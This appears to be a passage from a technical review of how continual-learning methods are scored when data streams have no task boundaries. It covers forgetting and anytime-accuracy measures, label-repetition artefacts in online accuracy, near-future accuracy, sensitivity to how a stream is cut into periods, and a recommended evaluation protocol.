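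The budget experiments include a reference model that retrains from scratch at every step, with a compute budget that grows with the amount of data. If a continual learner uses one unit of compute per step, it uses 20 units over 20 steps, while the reference model uses 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. Retraining only once, at the end, would also use 20 units, but the continual learner provides a reasonably current model at each of the 19 earlier steps as well. If an old model is good enough for most of the year, there is little reason to accept lower accuracy in exchange for those intermediate models.

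Language models usually come in versions with a date after which they have seen no training text, which suggests large scheduled updates. Developers can also continue pre-training, which means training an existing model further on new text. Korte and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ibrahim and co-authors in which a larger change in the text, from a mostly English collection to German web pages, required more replay of the old text. To set the amount of replay this way, developers have to know when the new data begin and how different they are. They can also shuffle the new text before training. So although continued pre-training is continual learning, it usually isn't data-incremental. Many developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders often can't check the details.

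Updating a model from a live stream comes closest to the data-incremental setting. Ghunaim and colleagues motivate it with Twitter, and Prabhu and colleagues with Instagram, but only as illustrations. Neither paper describes how these companies train their models. Van de Ven and colleagues name learning on the device itself as a practical use. For example, a hearing aid that adapts to its owner's surroundings would have little memory and would not be told when its owner changes rooms. It would also have very few labels, whereas most data-incremental benchmarks label every sample.

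## Scoring a learner when there are no tasks

The usual scores for continual learning come from a table of accuracies with a row for each task the learner has finished and a column for each task in the test. Let a(k, i) be the accuracy on task i after training on task k. With T tasks, the standard scores are

- final average accuracy = (1/T) Σᵢ a(T, i)
- forgetting = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ [a(i, i) − a(T, i)]
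- backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ [a(T, i) − a(i, i)]

The sums for forgetting and backward transfer leave out the last task. In this form, backward transfer is forgetting with the sign reversed. Some researchers measure forgetting from the highest accuracy the learner ever reached on a task instead of from a(i, i). The survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) calls a(i, i) the better guide to retained knowledge, but says both measures are useful.

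Forgetting and backward transfer need tasks because both use a(i, i), the accuracy on task i measured when training on that task ends. If the data shift gradually from cats to dogs, there is no such moment. Final accuracy is easier to adapt, since the experimenter can average over test samples instead of tasks. Researchers still often evaluate new online learning methods with the task-based scores. In 2026, for example, Wu and colleagues used accuracy on each task just after learning it, along with average forgetting, to compare ways of averaging a network's weights.

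### One run, scored in several ways

Suppose a network learns the digits 0 and 1 (A), then 2 and 3 (B), then 4 and 5 (C). The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, at five points in the stream, and the average over the digits seen so far.

| Point in the stream | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of A | 98 | – | – | 98 |
| Soon after the switch to B | 40 | 50 | – | 45 |
| End of B | 80 | 96 | – | 88 |
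| Soon after the switch to C | 30 | 24 | 60 | 38 |
| End of C | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80 |

The final average accuracy is 80%. Accuracy on A has fallen by 28 points since the end of A, and accuracy on B by 16 since the end of B, so average forgetting is 22 points. If the experimenter had treated the first four digits as a single task, accuracy on it would have fallen from 88% to 75%. Forgetting would be 13 points and final average accuracy 82.5%, although every prediction is the same. Only the accuracy over all six digits would still be 80%.

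Averaged anytime accuracy uses every test in the stream. If Aⱼ is the accuracy on all classes seen by test j, and there are n tests,

AAA = (1/n) Σⱼ Aⱼ

Here the score is (98 + 45 + 88 + 38 + 80)/5, or 69.8%. It can be computed without task boundaries, as long as the tests come at regular intervals and there is a rule for when a class counts as seen. On a blurred stream, a class might count as seen after a single stray sample. The score is also inflated on streams with separate tasks, as in the Si-Blurry results, because their early tests cover few classes. Testing on all classes from the start would lower the scores, but it would avoid both problems and make streams with different schedules easier to compare.

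De Lange and colleagues proposed worst-case accuracy to capture temporary drops such as the stability gap. When the learner is on task k, the score is

WC-ACC = (1/k) × accuracy on task k + (1 − 1/k) × average minimum on earlier tasks

Each minimum is the lowest accuracy on a task since the learner finished it. In the example, the minimum is 30% for A and 24% for B, an average of 27%. Worst-case accuracy is therefore 90/3 + 27 × 2/3 = 48%. Testing only at the end of each task would have given minimums of 70% and 80%, and a worst-case accuracy of 80%, the same as the final accuracy.

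Worst-case accuracy still depends on when a task ends, so De Lange and colleagues also defined windowed forgetting, the largest drop in accuracy on a test set within any w consecutive tests, averaged over the test sets. With w = 2, the largest drop is 58 points for A and 72 for B. Each class can have its own test set, so the measure needs no task boundaries. Windowed plasticity is the largest rise, calculated in the same way. Both measures depend on w and on the spacing of the tests, so researchers have to report these too.

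Minimum accuracy is also sensitive to noise. An accuracy of around 50% measured on 1,000 test images has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the lowest of several thousand such measurements tends to be below the true minimum. This error is small compared with the drops in accuracy that researchers have found at task switches.

The ordinary forgetting measure has another problem when classes accumulate. Accuracy on 0s and 1s can fall because the network has lost some of what it learned about them, or because it now has more wrong answers to choose from. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues therefore also used cumulative forgetting, which measures forgetting on the classes seen up to an earlier point and ignores the network's outputs for classes that came later. That point is normally the end of a task, but it could be any moment in the stream.

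### How the choice of score changes the ranking

In De Lange and colleagues' replay experiment on Mini-ImageNet, the final accuracy was 32.9% and the worst-case accuracy was 4.1%. The ranking of methods can also depend on the measure. The table gives some of Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues' results on Split CIFAR-100, in per cent, with 2,000 stored images. For the last column, they froze each network's features at the end of the stream and trained a new output layer on all the training data.

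| Method | Final | Averaged anytime | Worst-case | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replay | 28.2 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 44.9 |
| MIR | 29.4 | 33.1 | 11.6 | 43.4 |
| ER-ACE | 29.9 | 38.5 | 14.9 | 42.4 |
| SCR | 28.3 | 42.1 | 20.3 | 37.0 |

MIR's final accuracy is about a point higher than SCR's, but it scores about nine points lower on the two measures that cover the whole stream. Someone who uses the model throughout the stream would prefer SCR, though SCR also replays many more pictures per update. With a new output layer, random replay reaches 44.9%, close to the shuffled control's 45.8%, so its features are nearly as good as those learned from a shuffled stream. Most of the accuracy it loses to the order of the data is therefore lost in the output layer. SCR has the least useful features of the four by this test, even though it and random replay both have a final accuracy of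 about 28%.

Final accuracy alone also favours methods that have no trained model until the stream ends. GDumb, for example, trains on its buffer only when predictions are needed. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* reports that, with 100 stored pictures per class on Split CIFAR-10, GDumb reached 61.3%, compared with 53.7% for ER-ACE. However, GDumb's single training run at the end took about 50 times as much computation as ER-ACE. The paper gave GDumb an averaged anytime accuracy of zero because there was no trained network to test before that run. GDumb could make predictions earlier by retraining each time, but this would require correspondingly more computation.

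### Measuring lost information

Koh and colleagues, in their 2023 work on boundary-free streams, proposed a measure of forgetting that compares a network's predictions at any two moments. Let Y be the correct label of a test sample, and let P₁ and P₂ be the network's predictions for it at the earlier and later moment. The mutual information I(P; Y) is the number of bits that a prediction reveals about the label on average:

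I(P; Y) = Σ Pr(p, y) log₂ [Pr(p, y) / (Pr(p) Pr(y))]

It is zero if the predictions are unrelated to the labels. The knowledge lost between the two moments is what the earlier predictions add to the later ones:

loss = I(P₁, P₂; Y) − I(P₂; Y)

The knowledge loss ratio is this amount divided by I(P₁; Y), the information in the earlier predictions. The knowledge gained is I(P₁, P₂; Y) − I(P₁; Y). The knowledge gain ratio is the knowledge gained divided by H(Y) − I(P₁; Y), the information that the earlier predictions lacked. H(Y) is the total information in the correct labels, which is one bit if there are two equally common classes.

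Unlike accuracy, this measure detects forgetting within a class. Suppose half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and half of each were taken indoors. At the first test, the network gets every indoor picture right and guesses on the outdoor ones. At the second, it gets every outdoor picture right and guesses on the indoor ones. Its accuracy on each class is 75% both times, so forgetting measured by accuracy is zero.

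Either set of predictions alone provides 0.19 bits about the label. Together they provide 0.5 bits, because the network's two predictions agree half the time and are always right when they do, but the label could be either one when they disagree. The loss is therefore 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.31 bits, and the knowledge gain ratio is 0.31/0.81, or 38%.

But the knowledge loss ratio is 0.31/0.19, or about 165%. Koh and colleagues describe it as the proportion of past knowledge that was lost, which can't exceed 100%. The ratio can because two sets of predictions together can provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone. So it isn't a true proportion, although it is still zero when the earlier predictions add nothing.

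The ratio is also hard to estimate when there are many classes. CIFAR-100 has a million possible combinations of two predictions and a label, but only 10,000 test images. An estimate from raw counts would tend to overstate the information in the pair of predictions, and therefore also the loss. Comparing methods on the same test set is safer than comparing the ratios for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Koh and colleagues measured both ratios every 10,000 samples on the CIFAR streams. The next table shows average results, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 on a periodic Gaussian stream, where every class returns five times. SDP is their method, which uses a weighted average of the network's past weights as the teacher for distillation.

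| Method | Final accuracy | Knowledge loss ratio | Knowledge gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 67.29 | 17.87 | 22.44 |
| CLIB | 73.86 | 16.52 | 24.99 |
| SDP | 78.66 | 5.54 | 18.54 |

SDP gains the least new knowledge but has the highest accuracy because it loses much less old knowledge. Final accuracy alone would not show these gains and losses.

An earlier measure, in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (2020), counts the extra bits a later model needs to reconstruct past data exactly. If the later model needs fewer bits, forgetting counts as zero. Researchers can also calculate this measure at any point in a stream. It uses the probabilities a model assigns to the data, whereas Koh and colleagues' measure needs only the predicted labels.

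### Fixed and moving test sets

All the scores so far use held-out samples of what the learner has already seen. A fixed test set of this kind measures retention. To measure adaptation, the test set has to move with the stream. Online accuracy does this by testing the model on each new sample before training on it. If fₜ is the model after t samples, and the stream has n samples to predict,

online accuracy = (1/n) Σₜ 1[fₜ(xₜ₊₁) = yₜ₊₁]

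The term in brackets is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In practice, researchers usually test on the next batch.

The two kinds of test can give opposite results. For example, a stream might contain ten classes that arrive one after another, with 1,000 samples each. A program that always repeats the previous label would be wrong only on the first sample and at the nine switches, for an online accuracy of 99.9%. It would score 10% on a balanced test set of all ten classes.

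A fixed test set becomes outdated when labels change meaning. If doctors split one disease into two, a model that gives the new diagnosis is marked wrong until someone relabels the test set or removes the affected samples. A moving test set automatically contains the current labels, but it doesn't measure accuracy on rare classes that haven't appeared lately.

### High scores without seeing the picture

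Hammoud and colleagues showed that the label-repeating program can score well above chance on real datasets. They built a blind classifier, which predicts the most common of the last k labels and never receives a picture. On CGLM, it reached an online accuracy of 50% by repeating the last label. On CLOC, it reached the 17% mentioned earlier by using the last ten. Their random baselines scored 0.01% and 2%. The labels come in runs, presumably because people often upload several pictures of the same place together.

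They then tested whether a neural network could benefit from these runs in the same way. Their deliberately short-sighted method, OverAdapt, freezes a network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures and trains only the output layer, always on the newest samples. It makes one update per incoming batch. The table compares OverAdapt with versions that train the whole of a network pretrained on ImageNet, in per cent. Retention is the accuracy of the final model on held-out samples from the whole stream. (Hammoud and colleagues call this backward transfer, but it is an accuracy and not the difference defined above.)

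| Training | CGLM, online | CGLM, retention | CLOC, online | CLOC, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind classifier | 50 | – | 17 | – |
| OverAdapt | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Newest samples, whole network | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Random past samples, whole network | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

On CGLM, OverAdapt beat the best earlier method by more than 30 points in online accuracy but retained almost nothing. Most of its online accuracy came from training on the newest samples, since training the whole network on them did nearly as well. When the network trained on random past samples instead, online accuracy on CGLM fell by 44 points and retention rose by 35. Judged by online accuracy alone, that version would look like a failure, since it scored below the blind classifier on both datasets.

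OverAdapt scored 32 points more than the blind classifier on CGLM, so some of its lead must come from the pictures. It may, for example, distinguish the few landmarks that are common at that point in the stream. Online accuracy doesn't show how much of its score comes from the pictures and how much from repeated labels.

### Near-future accuracy

To remove the effect of the runs, Hammoud and colleagues skip the next S samples and test on the one after them:

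near-future accuracy = (1/n) Σₜ 1[fₜ(xₜ₊₁₊ₛ) = yₜ₊₁₊ₛ]

With S = 0, this measure is ordinary online accuracy. S is set to the smallest value at which the blind classifier does no better than chance. A larger shift would add more real change between the training and test samples, making adaptation harder to measure.

The shift was 256 samples (four batches) on CGLM and 16,384 samples (128 batches) on CLOC. With these shifts, the two versions that trained on the newest samples lost about 70 points on CGLM and at least 20 points on CLOC, where they had started at 27% and 24%. The versions that trained on random past samples scored about the same as before and now scored well above the other two.

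The shift also changes how good some earlier results look. For example, Prabhu, Cai and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method led by 35 points on CGLM in online accuracy, but a method that stores each labelled picture immediately can also benefit from runs. When Hammoud and colleagues allowed one update per batch, the method still had the best near-future accuracy on CGLM, at 29%, against 21% for the runner-up, an output layer trained on random past samples. With ten times the computing budget, the best method, at 38%, was replay with an output layer that compares only the directions of features and class weights.

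Hammoud and colleagues conclude that a learner adapts better if it retains and reuses past knowledge. Their results support this for these two datasets, where landmarks and places recur. But near-future accuracy and retention are not interchangeable. On CGLM, training batches that were half new samples and half random old ones gave nearly the same near-future accuracy as batches of only random old ones, but lower retention.

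Repeated labels can be a flaw in the stream or a legitimate clue, depending on how the system is used. Hammoud and colleagues call them spurious. If a system receives each correct label before it makes the next prediction, using the last label is sensible, and online accuracy measures what users would experience. If labels take a day to arrive, a shift of one day's data would be more realistic than the smallest shift that defeats the blind classifier. A shift of 16,384 samples may also hide real adaptation to events that end within a few thousand uploads.

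### Cutting a stream into test periods

Another way to score a continuous stream is to divide it into periods and treat each as a task, as CLEAR does. This makes it possible to measure forgetting and backward transfer again, but someone has to choose how long the periods are. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Nicolae Filat and co-authors tested how much that choice matters on 40 weeks of internet traffic from a Czech provider. A small transformer used two days of data from each of 100 internet addresses to predict one traffic measure, an average duration, ten minutes ahead.

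They cut the same 40 weeks into periods of 9, 30 or 44 days. Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so whatever the length, each period starts two days later in the week than the one before. Within each period, they used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The table gives mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, and forgetting, which here is the average rise in error above the lowest value reached for each earlier period. Lower is better for both.

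| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

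Elastic weight consolidation has the highest error with 9-day periods and the lowest with 44-day periods. But its lead over Learning without Forgetting at 44 days is tiny, and the table doesn't give the variation between training runs. The change is clearer for plain training, whose backward transfer is +0.36 with 9-day periods, which suggests that later training slightly helped with earlier periods, and −5.65 with 44-day periods, which suggests serious forgetting.

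The errors in different columns are on different scales because Filat and co-authors divided the target values in each period by the largest value in that period's training data. Longer periods tend to contain larger maximums, which would make the errors smaller, so rescaling is unlikely to explain the much higher errors at 44 days. However, "three times the error" has no clear meaning when the scales differ. Ratios within a column avoid this problem. For plain training, forgetting is 0.6% of the error with 9-day periods and 19% with 44-day periods.

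How the stream was cut into periods affected training as well as scoring. The network could train on each period's data repeatedly until its validation error stopped improving, so longer periods let it revisit data from a longer stretch of the stream. Elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting also act at the end of every period. The experiment shows that training and scoring together are sensitive to the cut, but not how much of the difference would remain if only the scoring changed.

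### Checking how fragile a cut is

Filat and co-authors also propose a check that requires no training, called boundary-profile sensitivity:

1. Measure how much the data differ between each pair of neighbouring periods, and between periods further apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which values in one period would have to move to match those in the other.
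2. Collect the distances between neighbours into one distribution and the remaining distances into another. These are the profiles of the cut.
3. Move every boundary at random by up to one day and calculate the profiles again.
4. Calculate the difference between the old and new profiles as √(½D₁² + ½D₂²), where D₁ is the distance between the two neighbour profiles and D₂ the distance between the other two.
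5. Repeat with other random moves and average the results.

A high value means that moving the boundaries slightly makes the sequence of periods look quite different. For instance, if a boundary falls next to a short burst of traffic, moving it by a day can put the whole burst into another period. The average over the 100 addresses was 0.12 for 9-day periods, 0.08 for 30-day periods and 0.06 for 44-day periods. Shifting all the boundaries by two days did not change this order.

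This comparison inevitably disadvantages short periods, because one day is 11% of a 9-day period but only 2% of a 44-day one. It is also unclear how well the profiles predict the scores. The 30- and 44-day cuts had the most similar profiles of any pair, yet forgetting made up 1% of plain training's error with the 30-day cut and 19% with the 44-day cut. The 9- and 30-day cuts had less similar profiles but produced about the same amount of forgetting. The check can flag a badly placed boundary, but it cannot show that a cut with a low value is the right one.

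### The same path in 5, 10 or 50 steps

Moving the boundaries can't change the accuracy of a learner that never uses them, but Korte and colleagues point out that it can change the forgetting score, as in the six-digit example above.

They also experimented with an artificial stream whose amount of change is known exactly. A small "teacher" network produces the correct answers, and a larger "student" network learns to reproduce them. The teacher's weights move gradually along a fixed path. They sampled this path at 5, 10 or 50 evenly spaced points and trained the student at each point in turn, for ten passes. Every run used 10,000 training samples in total, so the number of updates was also the same. At the end, they measured the student's error on every point along the path.

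The student's final errors were more uneven with 50 points than with fewer. It did worse on parts of the path where the teacher differed most from its final state, and better where the teacher resembled that state, even much earlier on the path. Reversing the order of the points reversed this pattern, and shuffling them removed it. Error also rose when the teacher's weights moved further. In another test, changes to the teacher's output layer caused more forgetting than changes to its earlier layers.

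In these experiments, changing the cut also changes the student's training data, since 5 points cover much less of the path than 50. The experiments therefore show that how an experimenter turns continuous change into tasks matters, not just how they score the result. All the students were small networks with the same optimiser, and Korte and colleagues leave tests on standard benchmarks to future work.

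### A protocol

The following protocol is for a single-pass image classification experiment, but most of it applies more widely.

1. Stream. Fix the order of the samples before training and publish it. If the stream is artificial, use the same samples with hard switches and with a schedule that changes gradually, and repeat each with at least five random class orders. State the size of the incoming batches, the horizon, the delay before labels arrive and any boundary signal the learner receives.

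2. Test data. Set aside a fixed test set that covers the whole stream, and record the results for each class. Use the incoming samples as a moving test set, and always test on them before training. In a natural stream, put all pictures from the same photographer or video on the same side of the split. Otherwise, near-copies of training pictures will inflate retention. If labels change their meaning, keep the old and new labels of the affected test samples and score them separately.

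3. Timing. Test after a fixed number of samples, wherever the stream happens to be. Testing after every update is expensive. An update on 10 new and 10 replayed pictures takes about as much computation as 60 forward passes, while a test on 1,000 pictures takes 1,000. Testing every 100 updates adds only about 17% to the cost of training. To catch brief drops, add some short stretches with a test after each update. In an artificial stream, the experimenter can put these at the hidden switches, because testing doesn't change the learner.

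4. Controls. Run the same method with the same computation on the shuffled stream, to isolate the effect of order. Run it on the original stream with the task identifier or boundaries disclosed, if it can use them, to isolate the effect of withholding them. Include plain sequential training, random replay and the blind classifier. When comparing batch sizes or replay ratios, keep the number of updates the same or report the difference.

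5. Budget. Set limits on computation and memory before choosing a method, and count everything the method needs, including sample selection, stored copies of the network and work done at test time. This last item can be large. In *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, iCaRL used about 17 times as much computation as plain replay on Split CIFAR-100, largely because it recalculated its class averages from the whole buffer for every test.

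6. Tuning. Choose the learning rate, detection thresholds and all other settings using only an early part of the stream, such as the first fifth, or a separate stream. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues used the first 4 of 20 tasks, and let the learner see each batch only as it would in the real run. Settings that work for 20 classes may be poor for 100, but a deployed learner would face the same uncertainty. Koh and colleagues instead tuned their method on one CIFAR-10 stream and kept the settings for the other datasets, which makes the results on those datasets the fairer test. Choose the shift S for near-future accuracy in advance as well, from the early part of the stream or from the expected label delay.

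7. Results. Publish the accuracy curves for both test sets, with the variation between runs. In a table, give final retention accuracy, averaged anytime accuracy, the largest drop within a stated window, and online and near-future accuracy, along with computation and memory. Report forgetting only together with the division into tasks or periods that it depends on. If that division is arbitrary, calculate forgetting again from the same saved predictions with shorter periods, longer periods and shifted boundaries, and report the whole range.
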